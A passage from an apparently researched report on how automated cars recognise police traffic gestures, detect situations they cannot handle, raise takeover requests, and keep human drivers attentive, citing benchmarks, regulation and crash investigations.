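The best-known result is a neural network from Mishra and colleagues (2021), credited with almost 97% accuracy in about 0.6 seconds. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) cites it in roughly those terms, but the original figures mean something slightly different.

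One gesture-recognition system picks out the authorised person from everyone else in the image, builds a three-dimensional model of that person's hands, and then classifies the gesture as one of six types, two for stop and four for directing traffic from one side to another. It models the hands mainly because gloves hide the details that distinguish the palm from the back of the hand, and the side shown can change what a signal means.

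The network correctly classified 96.70% of 35,291 single video frames. It did best on the stop signal seen from the front, at 99.27%, and worst on one of the turning signals, at 94.16%. Most errors occurred at the start or end of a movement. Mishra and colleagues also report that the system recognised every complete gesture, which is the more useful result, but they do not say how many there were. The network compares two frames 0.625 seconds apart, and the computation itself took 0.432 seconds on a small onboard computer.

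The test has larger limits than these. All the scored frames contained a traffic gesture, so the percentage does not show how often the system would mistake a pedestrian's wave to a friend for an order. The researchers tried the stage that finds the authorised person on only a handful of pictures from websites and published no error rate for it. The 97% therefore covers only part of one of the six decisions at the crash scene, identifying the type of gesture.

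A newer classifier comes closer to what a car needs. In *RSC-GestureNet*, Li, Gao and Fu (2026) trained it on Chinese police signals, using only past frames, as a moving car must. The software estimates the position of 17 points on the officer's body and gives less weight to points it cannot locate well. This weighting matters most for the wrists and elbows, which carry most of the meaning. The software can also give no answer when its confidence is low.

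On the official test videos, the system chose correctly among eight commands and "no gesture" 93.33% of the time. A program that always output "no gesture" would have scored 56.59%. The system produced the correct command an average of 0.15 seconds after the officer changed signal, not counting the time needed to process the video, plan a response and brake.

The classifier performed worst on stop signals. It missed about 9% of them, nearly always by classifying them as no gesture, and about a fifth of its "stop" outputs were wrong. Li and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the classifier rarely mistook "stop" for a command to move, an error they had penalised during training. This is only partly reassuring, because a car that detects no gesture at a green light will drive on anyway.

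The classifier also did worse in poor light. When the researchers darkened the frames of three test videos, its average score across the classes was about 81%, compared with 92% on the full test in normal light. The two sets of videos differ, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a dark image shows how one cause could upset several of the six decisions together.

### Standard signals and improvised ones

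China's police use a standard set of eight signals: stop, forward, left turn, wait to turn left, right turn, change lane, slow down and pull over. This makes the signals easier to classify, so long as the officer performs them properly. It helps much less with the other parts of following an instruction. "Change lane" is probably the nearest command to the wave at the crash, but it does not specify that the new lane is for oncoming traffic or that the red light no longer applies.

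There is little data even for standard signals. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, describes a public collection of 21 videos in which people imitate the eight Chinese gestures, some of them indoors or on a pavement. *Visual Hand Gesture Recognition with Deep Learning* (2025) reports 3,354 gestures in a police dataset that also has 21 videos and is probably the same one. The videos that Li and colleagues used show the same eight gestures in the same square format, so they may well come from this collection too, in which case much of the field's progress is based on a few hours of acted gestures.

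Another set, Traffic Control Gesture, has 250 sequences from five people, but it contains only their joint positions, not images. *Gesture Matters* (2026) notes that data on ordinary pedestrians are also scarce and that one of the existing sets is a simulation.

Outside such systems, and often in the first minutes after a crash anywhere, people improvise. An officer may sweep a torch, point at a driver and then at a gap, or push both palms forward to make a car back up. No list covers every such gesture, so researchers have turned to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Because these models are trained on huge collections of pictures and writing, they might interpret a gesture that nobody labelled for them.

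### Testing vision-language models on gestures

Bossen and colleagues ran the most direct test of this idea in 2025. They made two datasets. For one, Acted Traffic Gestures, a single actor following no official code performed eight signals against a white wall, one to two metres from a camera at about dashcam height. The signals include waving a car forward, telling it to reverse and hailing it, and two combine a stop signal for the car with permission for other traffic to move. Each clip lasts one to four seconds.

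The second dataset, Instructive Traffic Gestures In-the-Wild, is closer to the problem. It has 18 videos from the four cameras of a Tesla driving through a town where police were directing traffic for a bicycle race. Some show a single officer with a few cones, and others show several officers at a junction blocked by police cars. The researchers released these videos without labels and did not score any model on them, so all the published results come from the recordings of the actor in front of the wall.

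The study tested VideoLLaMA2, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2, which can all run offline on a single graphics card. None had been trained specifically on traffic gestures. The models received eight frames at a time, about a quarter of a second of video, and had three tasks.

In the captioning task, the models described the gesture, and a program measured how closely each description matched one written by a licensed driver. The researchers tried five prompts, from no prompt to one explaining that an AI system would use the answer to drive. In the classification task, the models chose among nine labels such as "stop", "reverse" and "hail".

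| Who described or classified the gesture | Caption similarity (mean) | Classification accuracy | Classification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model misses a gesture and when it reports one wrongly. The accuracy column overstates Qwen2's performance, because the model answered "stop" 56 times out of 62. VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail" 53 times. VideoLLaMA3 used several labels and did quite well on "stop" and "hail", but confused "reverse" with "stop".

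For the remaining task, one person read the captions aloud while another acted them out, and software compared the movements with the original video. In the one clip reported, "reverse", the reference caption gave the closest match, with an error of around 300. The error was about 400 for the two VideoLLaMA models and about 600 for Qwen2. The method is ingenious, but its measurements are still weak because the re-enactor was a different height from the actor and could not easily keep time with the reading.

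Bossen and colleagues conclude that none of the models is reliable enough to trust. That is fair for these three models, but a test with eight clips and one actor is weak evidence about the technology in general. The low human scores suggest that a quarter of a second is often too short even for people to identify a gesture, and the experts had the advantage of knowing the whole video and its title. The classification task also left out one of the hardest parts, because it scored only the signal meant for the car in clips that combined two signals.

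### From the gesture to the right action

*SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, August 2026) tests recognising a gesture separately from choosing how to respond to it. It gave five models photographs of six hand gestures, each with a sentence about where the person was, such as on a factory floor or in a lane with moving vehicles. The model had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses: stop at once, slow down or pay more attention, call for help, do nothing, or check with a human.

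GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models, named the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. In the lane with moving vehicles, it chose correctly 47.7% of the time. Better gesture recognition would hardly have helped, since the score rose only to 56.2% when the researchers supplied the name of the gesture in words. A simple table that matched each gesture to its most common answer, regardless of where the person stood, would have scored 62.5%.

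The kind of mistake matters too. GPT-4o recognised the gesture but wrongly chose not to intervene in 20.4% of all cases, and intervened needlessly in 2.9%. Three of the other models intervened needlessly more often than they wrongly failed to intervene. Checking with a human was the right answer a quarter of the time, but four of the five models almost never chose it.

These numbers deserve some caution. A small group of researchers decided the right answers for just 48 combinations of gesture and place, and some are debatable. For example, Kim and colleagues say a car should slow down for a thumbs-up from someone standing in a live lane, but they did not measure how often other people would agree. The still photographs also leave out waving. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, several generations behind the best models of late 2026. The result is good evidence that a model can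 be better at one of the two skills than the other, but poor evidence of how large the gap is today.

Part of the missing information may be audible. An officer who wants a particular driver's attention will often face the car and blow a whistle or shout. Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026), in *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, argue that cameras alone leave it unclear when a gesture is meant for the car, and that microphones could help. They suggest software that detects whistles, sirens and shouts, and turns spoken words such as "stop" or "back up" into a few standard commands. They expect the main benefit to be caution, because a car that detects an urgent shout could slow down or ask its driver to take over.

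The argument is plausible, and it is relevant to the decision that gesture classifiers mostly leave out. But Greer and colleagues have not built or tested the outside microphones, and their gesture data contain no sound from outside the car. A whistle at a busy junction could also be meant for someone else.

### Understanding the crash itself

The officer's wave makes more sense to a driver who understands that two cars have collided and one lane is blocked. Two tests from 2026 measure whether models can work this out from video.

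*CrashSight* (Gan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains about 13,000 multiple-choice questions on 250 crashes filmed by roadside cameras. The questions cover who was involved, how the collision happened, the order of events and the result. The best model without special training, InternVL3-8B, answered 68.7% correctly. Training on similar questions raised the score of another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 62.9% to 76.4%. Human experts scored 94.7%. The trained model nearly matched them on questions designed to elicit invented facts, scoring 97.8% against their 99.2%, but it scored only 63.2% on identifying the people and vehicles involved.

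That last weakness would matter at a crash, where the car has to tell drivers from rescuers. However, the models were small and received only four frames per video, and a roadside camera views the scene from above rather than from a car's position in the queue.

Damodharan, Alshami and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOPILOT VQA*, instead used dashboard cameras, running an open competition on more than 600 clips of collisions, near misses and uneventful driving. The best of 59 teams scored about 66%, and many entries scored near 40%. The organisers conclude that current models are better at perception than at reasoning about causes and prevention. This conclusion fits the SafeGesture result, but it is more an informed guess than a finding, because they published no breakdown by question type and no human score.

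### Planning from spoken instructions

Even if the car could turn the officer's wave into a sentence, such as "Go left around the wrecks, then back into your lane," it would still have to turn that sentence into a path. The doScenes dataset lets researchers study this step. Its annotators watched nuScenes clips and wrote down what a passenger might have told a taxi driver to produce the movement in each clip.

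Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues gave these instructions to OpenEMMA, an open-source driving model that uses front-camera images and the car's recent motion to plan a short path. They measured the average distance between the planned path and the car's actual path across 849 scenes.

The headline 98.7% reduction in average error is misleading on its own because a few extreme failures dominated the average. Without instructions, the model occasionally planned a path far outside the scene, often when the car should have stayed still. Once the researchers removed about 20 of the worst scenes, the error was 2.88 metres without instructions and slightly worse, at 2.93 metres, with a typical instruction. The best-worded instruction for each scene reduced the error to 2.73 metres, a 5.1% improvement on no instructions, but the researchers could identify that wording only after comparing the results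 with the real path.

The instructions prevented some absurd plans but otherwise did little. This is disappointing, because the annotators had seen what the car did and their sentences partly revealed the answer. Instructions of four words or fewer, the kind an officer is likely to shout, made the plans worse on average.

The experiment used a single small language model, and no vehicle was driven on its output. Each clip took about 20 minutes to process. The experiment showed that words can change a planned path, and that the exact wording affects the path more than one would want in a safety system.

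### The case that cars can already do this, or soon will

Developers have claimed for years that their cars follow hand signals. According to TTNews' *First Responders Work With Developers to ‘Teach’ Self-Driving Cars to Pull Over*, Waymo spokeswoman Alexis Georgeson said in early 2019 that the company's cars could tell police from civilians in the road and obey police signals. Waymo supplied a video from Tempe, Arizona, where an officer was directing traffic after a power cut had put out the traffic lights. The car stopped, waited for the cross traffic and an oncoming car turning left, and went when the officer waved it through.

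The video shows that the car could handle one real junction where an officer was present. It does not show that the car responded to the officer's wave, since a cautious car might also have treated the dark traffic lights as a stop sign and gone when the way was clear. The officer also did not ask the car to break a rule, as the officer at the crash does. In addition, a company chooses which videos to release.

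Tandon and colleagues cite more recent support, a 2024 review by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which found that some robotaxis on the road could respond to police gestures. The review is better evidence than a company's own video, but they give no success rate from it. They also say it is unclear how well gesture recognition works in smoke or bad weather, or when something blocks the view.

The crash of 8 May supports part of Waymo's claim, because the car's only error was about how long the order lasted, which a demonstration of hand signals would not normally test.

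A more ambitious argument is that the six decisions will stop being separate engineering problems. A general model has already learned a good deal about uniforms, crashes and traffic law, and could in principle interpret a gesture that is not on any list, much as a person does on a first visit to a foreign city. Developers are now connecting such models to vehicle controls. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) explains that a vision-language-action model combines perception, reasoning and the choice of action in a single system, whereas a vision-language model only interprets the scene.

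*Vega* (2026) describes a model that learned from a large set of driving scenes with written instructions. Given the same scene and three different instructions, it plans three different manoeuvres and generates pictures of how each would look. This is a clear advance on models that accept only a few fixed commands. But the instructions are given as text, so someone must first work out what the officer means.

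*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (November 2026) describes a fairly small model that produces throttle and steering commands and a written account of its reasoning. Its developers trained it further on formal traffic rules. Those rules would need to include the exceptions an officer can make at a crash, or the training might only make the car more likely to disobey the officer. The written reasoning is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't prove why the car acted as it did. Separate parts of the model produce the controls and the text, so the text could mention the officer while the controls respond to the red light.

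The optimists are probably right that general models will overtake gesture classifiers. The poor scores reported above come mostly from models that were small, old or untrained for the task, and results on the crash questions show that a little training can help a lot. The harder problem may be running these models in a car. Bossen and colleagues left GPT-4o out of their main test because it needs an internet connection, and a driving system has to respond within a fraction of a second using the car's own computer. A large model in a data centre might interpret the wave perfectly, but a car that has lost its connection at the scene couldn't use it.

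## How a vehicle detects a situation it cannot handle

A car that cannot interpret an officer's directions may still be safe if it requests human help in time. Its software must first detect the problem, which is easy when the car is approaching a motorway exit, harder when sun glare impairs a camera, and hardest when the camera images are clear but the software misinterprets them.

### Known limits, faults and misread scenes

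The simplest trigger is a limit known in advance. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the rule for Level 3 motorway systems, calls this a "planned event" and gives the motorway exit as an example. The car can detect the exit using only a map and its own position. At 100 km/h, an exit two kilometres ahead is 72 seconds away, which leaves plenty of time to issue a takeover request.

The regulation also covers "unplanned events", which engineers expect without knowing when or where they will happen. Its examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and approaching emergency or enforcement vehicles, so a carmaker can hardly treat police on the road as unforeseeable. But the car usually has to detect these events with its own sensors, and it may detect them late. The first version of *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) capped the speed at 60 km/h and required the sensors to have a forward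 range of at least 46 metres, which a car at that speed covers in less than three seconds.

Faults are another trigger. The regulation requires the system to check continuously for failures and for the range of its sensors. A dead camera is easy to detect because it sends nothing, but a dazzled or dusty one keeps sending pictures, and software has to judge whether they are still good enough.

Tesla's software has been poor at detecting situations it cannot handle. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one fatal, in which Teslas using FSD met conditions such as glare or airborne dust. The system relies on cameras alone, and Tesla had added software to detect when their view was impaired. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software missed the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later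 update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

In a follow-up letter to Tesla in July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long it takes to recognise the others and alert the driver. Anyone assessing a system that depends on a human backup should probably ask the same questions.

A vehicle can misread a scene while every part works and every measurement is within range. Suppose the detector labels a police officer at a crash "pedestrian" with high confidence. The prediction software then predicts that the officer will cross the road, and the planner waits for a gap or a green light. Any check that relies on the same label will miss the error. The result is a silent failure, in which the system handles the situation wrongly and gives no warning because it has not detected a problem. Waymo's construction-zone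 recall partly involved this kind of failure, since the company said that its cars had sometimes failed to recognise the zone.

Faults can also be silent, as the Tesla crashes show. Engineers can add a sensor that measures glare, but no sensor measures whether the vehicle has misunderstood a situation. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) notes that silent failures can arise in perception, decision-making or control, and cites an experiment in which lane-keeping failed without warning. Drivers who were busy with something else responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often.

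Silent failures are also hard to count afterwards. Under the 2021 text, the car's recorder logs whether each takeover request was caused by a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure, or a driver who is unavailable, absent or unbuckled. If the system misreads the officer and issues no request, the recorder makes no such entry.

### Checks against the operating domain

The most direct method is to compare current conditions with those the designers allowed for. Engineers specify the permitted values, such as road type, maximum speed and heaviest rain. The car estimates each value as it drives and responds when one is no longer permitted. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reports that such monitoring can detect an approaching limit and reduce what the system does before its normal driving becomes unsafe.

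*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through an example with automated trucks that travel between depots. In heavy snow, a truck has to estimate the snowfall, recognise that it exceeds the truck's limit, and carry out a manoeuvre to reduce the risk. If the truck underestimates the snowfall, the later steps never happen. Once the trucks are in service, the developer should therefore keep measuring how often they fail to detect snowfall.

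The crash scene could pass every check of this kind, because the road is approved, the weather is fine and the speed is low. Engineers could add "nobody is directing traffic" to the list of conditions, but the car would then need a reliable way to detect someone directing traffic.

The gap has a more general cause. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, points out that engineers mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot write a full specification. The limits they can write down may not match what the model has learned. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) illustrate this with traffic signs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may have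 seen too few examples to learn it, or the developers may have tuned the training in a way that left it out. Checking whether a sign is within the operating domain can therefore help only with the Chinese sign.

### Confidence scores and disagreement among models

A detector attaches a score between 0 and 1 to each object it reports, and the car can slow down or ask for help when an important score is low. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the detector is right. Of all the objects scored at 0.9, about 90% should be correct:

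P(correct | score = s) = s

Engineers test whether a detector's confidence scores are accurate by grouping detections by score and counting the correct ones in each group. If the detector is overconfident, they can rescale its scores, but a correction based on ordinary roads may not work at a crash scene at night.

Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) found in *PaniCar* that flashing emergency lights can sharply reduce a detector's confidence that it is looking at a car. They filmed a car through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 for 30 seconds, with emergency lights off for the first half and flashing for the second, and ran four publicly available detectors on the footage. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence stayed above 0.9. With the lights flashing, it fluctuated, falling below 0.4 for three of the detectors. In one pair of images, the score dropped from 0.98 to 0.03.

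The experiment shows that flashing emergency lights, which should trigger a request for human help, can also keep a detector from recognizing the vehicle carrying them. It does not explain why Teslas have hit parked emergency vehicles, because the effect appeared mainly in the dark and the researchers did not have access to Tesla's detector. One possible remedy is to treat a detection score that rises and falls in time with a flashing light as a warning in itself.

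Even a perfectly calibrated score applies only to what engineers designed the detector to classify. A score of 0.98 for "pedestrian" can be correct for a police officer on foot, but it does not indicate whether the officer is giving orders.

Disagreement among several models is a second warning sign. Developers train several networks for the same task, each from different random starting settings, and run them side by side. The networks tend to agree on familiar scenes and diverge on unfamiliar ones, so the car can treat wide disagreement as a reason for caution. *Mimir* (2025) notes that this method can detect a shift away from the training data, but that training several models makes it much more expensive to deploy.

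A version that needs less computing power uses one planner that proposes many possible paths. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tried this in a simulator, where a simple rule that took the planner's uncertainty into account raised the driving score by only 1.7%. The method also has a weakness at the crash, because models trained on the same recordings can make the same mistakes. If those recordings included no traffic officers, the models may all classify an officer as a pedestrian.

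### Inputs unlike the training data

Novelty detection checks whether the current image resembles the ones the model was trained on. In a common version, a network turns each training image into a list of numbers that summarises its content, and engineers work out which region those lists occupy. On the road, the software converts each new image in the same way and flags it if its list falls too far outside that region. This method suits changes that affect the whole image. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

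A novelty detector may respond to the wrong difference, though. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that separated pictures of damaged and undamaged roads almost perfectly. But the two sets of pictures came from different cameras and places, and the researchers concluded that the detector had mostly learned to tell the sources apart.

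Everything in a crash scene may look familiar to the vehicle, because the training data contain plenty of people, police cars, cones and red lights. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) call a scene a semantic anomaly when familiar objects stand in an unusual relation to each other, such as traffic lights carried on the back of a truck. One of their real examples shows police cars crossing the road diagonally. A detector that looks only for unfamiliar objects has little to flag in such a scene.

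### Language models that judge whether a scene makes sense

Vision-language models might notice an odd relation between things in a scene, because they have learned something about how roads normally work. Brusnicki and colleagues had a model describe each picture in four parts (the street, the signs and signals, the things that move, and the weather and light) before it decided whether the scene was abnormal. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 90% of abnormal scenes this way, up from 62% when it was asked a single yes-or-no question.

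They then used the method to label thousands of real road images, had people correct many of the labels, and trained a much smaller model on the result. On a balanced test set of 1,020 images, the small model detected 90.8% of the abnormal scenes and classified 93.8% of all images correctly, taking 0.08 seconds per image. This is the strongest result of the three experiments described here. However, the model classified single images, which cannot show the movement of an officer waving.

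Runwal and colleagues ran a model called Cosmos-Reason1-7B on 224 video clips from Britain's hazard perception test for learner drivers, showing it five frames from each five-second window. It flagged 51 of the 66 windows with a hazard (77.3%), but also 84 of the 180 normal ones. Each answer took about half a second on a powerful graphics card. A compressed version of the model caught only 7 of the 66 hazards. Its overall accuracy was still higher, at 68.7% compared with 59.8%, because it rarely raised an alarm and most of the windows were normal, so accuracy is a bad way to choose a monitor for rare events.

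In November 2026, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, an overlapping group at New York University, tested a monitor that judges the car's behaviour as well as the scene (*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*). A model watched the first part of a clip, predicted whether the driver should continue, slow, stop or wait, and then compared this with what the car did. In one scenario, a car reaches a charged fire hose lying across the lane. It should stop and wait for someone to wave it through, and it fails if it treats the hose as debris and drives over it.

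On 235 computer-generated clips, the new method caught 77.3% of wrong actions, compared with 53.6% for a model that judged the video in one step. It also raised false alarms on 15 of the 125 normal clips, up from 9. A variant of the method caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a stop sign on a billboard, but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard. Ignoring a police officer is the second kind of error. The typical clip took 46.9 seconds to process on a data-centre chip, so for now the method is a tool for reviewing recordings.

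All three monitors look for odd scenes or behaviour, which is slightly different from looking for situations that a particular car cannot handle. A deer in the road is odd, for example, but most cars only need to brake. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) argues that a monitor has to account for the vehicle's strengths and limits, since a car tuned for congested streets will fail differently from one tuned for rural highways.

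### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alarms

Suppose that a car meets one scene that needs a person for every 10,000 ordinary ones, and that its detector catches 99% of the true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones. Over those 10,001 scenes, it raises 0.99 true alarms on average and 100 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

If a scene lasts ten seconds, the driver gets a false alarm about every 17 minutes and a real one about every 28 hours.

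Headline scores make the published monitors look closer to usable than they are, because the test sets contain so many abnormal scenes. The figures from Brusnicki and colleagues imply that their small model wrongly flagged about 16 of 510 ordinary images, or 3%. If only one image in 10,000 showed a true case, that model would raise roughly 350 false alarms for each correct one.

With a higher threshold score for sounding an alarm, the detector gives fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. The table assumes that the scores of ordinary and real cases form two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the 99% and 1% above.

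| Threshold | True cases caught | False alarms per 10,000 ordinary scenes | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99.9% | 500 | 500 |
| Low | 99% | 100 | 101 |
| Medium | 94% | 10 | 11 |
| High | 82% | 1 | 1.2 |
| Very high | 65% | 0.1 | 0.15 |

In real systems, the trade-off between catching failures and classifying cases correctly is much worse. *Centaur* (2025) tested whether a driving planner's own uncertainty could identify its failures. At the lowest threshold, the method caught 47.2% of the failures, but only 34.9% of its classifications were correct overall. At the highest threshold, 71.2% were correct, but the method caught only 7.4% of the failures.

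The right threshold depends on how much harm missed cases and false alarms cause. A missed case can end in a collision with an oncoming car or a firefighter. A false alarm makes a Level 3 driver take over unnecessarily, and drivers who get many of them may stop taking requests seriously. In a driverless taxi, a false alarm causes a needless stop or takes up remote staff. If Waymo's half a million weekly trips average 15 minutes each, the 1% detector would produce about 450,000 false alarms a week.

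An alarm is worth raising when the probability of a real problem, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the probability of a false alarm multiplied by the harm of raising one. If 1% of alarms are real, a miss has to be about 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. Failing to warn of a collision may well be that harmful, but this calculation leaves out how repeated false alarms weaken the driver's response to a real one.

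Runwal and colleagues rated a missed hazard D and a false alarm B on the car industry's hazard scale, which runs from A to D, the most serious grade. They aimed to catch at least 90% of hazards and to have at least 80% of alarms be real. They consider the second target met, but the figure they cite comes from a test set of still pictures, 79% of which showed road damage. On video, only 37.8% of alarms were real. If there were one real hazard per 10,000 ordinary scenes, meeting both targets would allow about one false alarm per 44,000 ordinary scenes.

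They also suggest waiting for several positive results in a row before acting. If errors were independent, requiring two would cut a 1% false-alarm rate to 0.01%. But a misleading billboard is still there a second later, so the real improvement would be smaller, and each extra check takes time that the driver may need.

Setting different thresholds for different responses may work better. Slowing down gently does little harm, so a car can do it on weak evidence and request a takeover only on stronger evidence.

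### What could trigger a request at the crash

A car only has to detect that someone may be directing traffic to ask for help, even if it cannot understand the officer's wave. A spring 2026 proposal for UN guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, takes this approach. Automated systems would need ways to detect and respond to instructions from "road safety agents", and a system with a fallback user could respond by handing over control.

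Several cues are visible well before the officer's gesture. Suppose a car approaching at 50 km/h can detect flashing lights from 200 metres and recognise the officer's hand signals from 40 metres (both distances are guesses). A request based on the lights would come about 14 seconds before the car reaches the officer, and one based on the hand signals about 3 seconds before. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) uses the lights as the feature to detect because they are a constant part of emergency vehicles across many countries. Given the PaniCar findings, however, relying on cameras alone to detect the lights at night would be unwise.

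Flares are probably the most specific cue, since they have few other uses on a road, but they are small and many crashes have none. A parked police car is weaker evidence, because the officer may only be writing a ticket. It is stronger evidence if the car stands across a lane with its lights on. A person in the carriageway is a strong cue on a motorway but a weak one in a city centre, where people cross all the time. An officer directing traffic stays in the road, so someone who has stood between the lanes for ten seconds, facing the traffic, is not crossing. Vehicles ahead crossing a solid line one after another are also a good sign that something has overridden the markings.

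Combining cues eases the false-alarm problem because true cases are more common among scenes with several cues. Suppose that one in 20 scenes with both flashing lights and a person in the road needs human help (another invented figure). The detector that catches 99% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of other scenes would then be right in about 84% of its alarms, instead of 1%. In practice it would do somewhat worse, since scenes with flashing lights are harder to read than ordinary ones. At the crash, a vehicle might sensibly slow down on any one strong cue and issue a takeover request on two. A vehicle without a driver could ask remote staff instead, as one correctly did about a school bus.

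This rule would miss an officer directing traffic alone at a junction after a power cut, with no flares and the patrol car parked round the corner. The approaching vehicle would have only the person and the dark traffic lights as cues.

The car should also keep the warning active after a cue disappears from view. A warning that lasted until the car had left the junction, or until someone confirmed that the car could go, might have prevented the Waymo crash of 8 May. It would also cause some needless waiting after the officer had gone.

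## Keeping the driver ready to take over

If a Level 2 car misreads a police officer's directions and gives no warning, the last defence is a driver who is watching the road and can brake. US crash investigators have repeatedly found that drivers of such cars were looking elsewhere, often because the car had driven well until then.

### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial and report its occasional double steps. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of them. Attention may decline more slowly in a car, because a road is more interesting than a dial and a driver has more to lose. But Mackworth's volunteers had double steps to report several times every half hour, far more often than a good Level 2 system needs correcting on a motorway.

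Growing trust makes this worse. In a 1993 study by the psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers did some flight simulator tasks by hand while an automated system handled another and sometimes failed. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system's reliability stayed constant caught far fewer of its failures than those whose system's reliability varied. Volunteers monitored the automation well when that was their only task, so boredom is only part of the explanation. People also shift their attention to whatever seems to need it, which in a car that steers itself may be a phone.

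The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US crashes but cannot make rules, cites the experiment in its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The board also cites on-road studies in which drivers handled devices more, and looked away for longer, with a Level 2 system on than when driving themselves. The system may not have caused all of that difference, since a driver who wants to answer a message has a reason to switch it on first.

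The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who was writing mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, and so needs more skill than usual. But skill fades without practice, and automation takes away the practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most investment in training.

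An officer waving cars across a solid line and past a red light fits her description well. The situation would be awkward even for someone who had been driving all day, and the Level 2 driver faces it after hours of doing very little. The argument about lost practice is weaker for cars, at least for now, because most drivers have years of experience and still drive themselves part of the time. It will matter more for people who learn to drive in cars that can steer themselves through city streets.

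### Different duties at Level 2 and Level 3

A Level 2 driver has to notice the car's mistakes without being prompted, so they must know roughly what the car should do next and act when it does something else. A Level 3 driver only has to stay able to respond to a takeover request.

At Level 2, carmakers therefore mainly have to monitor whether the driver is looking at the road and following what happens there. At Level 3, the car has to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and awake. UN Regulation 157 treats a driver as available only if the car has detected at least two signs of availability in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate movement of the head or body.

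The safety board has tended to blur this distinction. In comments to NHTSA, NTSB (2021) wrote that Level 2 systems, "and in some respects Level 3", require the driver to monitor the highway. Under J3016 the Level 3 driver has no such duty. Level 2 depends on the driver staying vigilant, but Level 3 drivers normally aren't, so the designer has to allow time for them to catch up after a request to take over.

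To take over, an attentive driver also needs controls within easy reach. The same comments describe a driverless shuttle that had a minor crash in Las Vegas on its first day of operation. The attendant on board was paying attention but could not easily reach the manual controller.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A paid safety driver sat behind the wheel to correct the car's experimental driving system. According to the safety board's 2019 report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit her.

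The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and lacking adequate measures against complacency. According to the board, Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber and Volvo arranged for those systems to stay on while the experimental software was driving.

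The Tempe crash was a single case with obvious misconduct, so it cannot show how often safety drivers stop watching. It does show that pay, training and a formal duty to watch are not enough by themselves to keep a driver attentive. Ordinary car owners have the same duty but are neither paid nor trained for it.

### Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles

The largest body of evidence on Level 2 drivers comes from Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance system. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 because Teslas using Autopilot kept hitting stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA noted that in many cases the crews were attending to an earlier collision. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the investigation initially covered about 765,000 cars and 11 crashes, at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones.

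The investigation grew to cover 956 crashes of all kinds, and NHTSA sorted 467 of them into three groups. The numbers appear in IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*:

| Type of crash | Number | Share of the 467 |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or to hit less hard | 211 | 45% |
| The car left the road in poor grip, for example on a wet surface | 145 | 31% |
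| The car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 | 24% |

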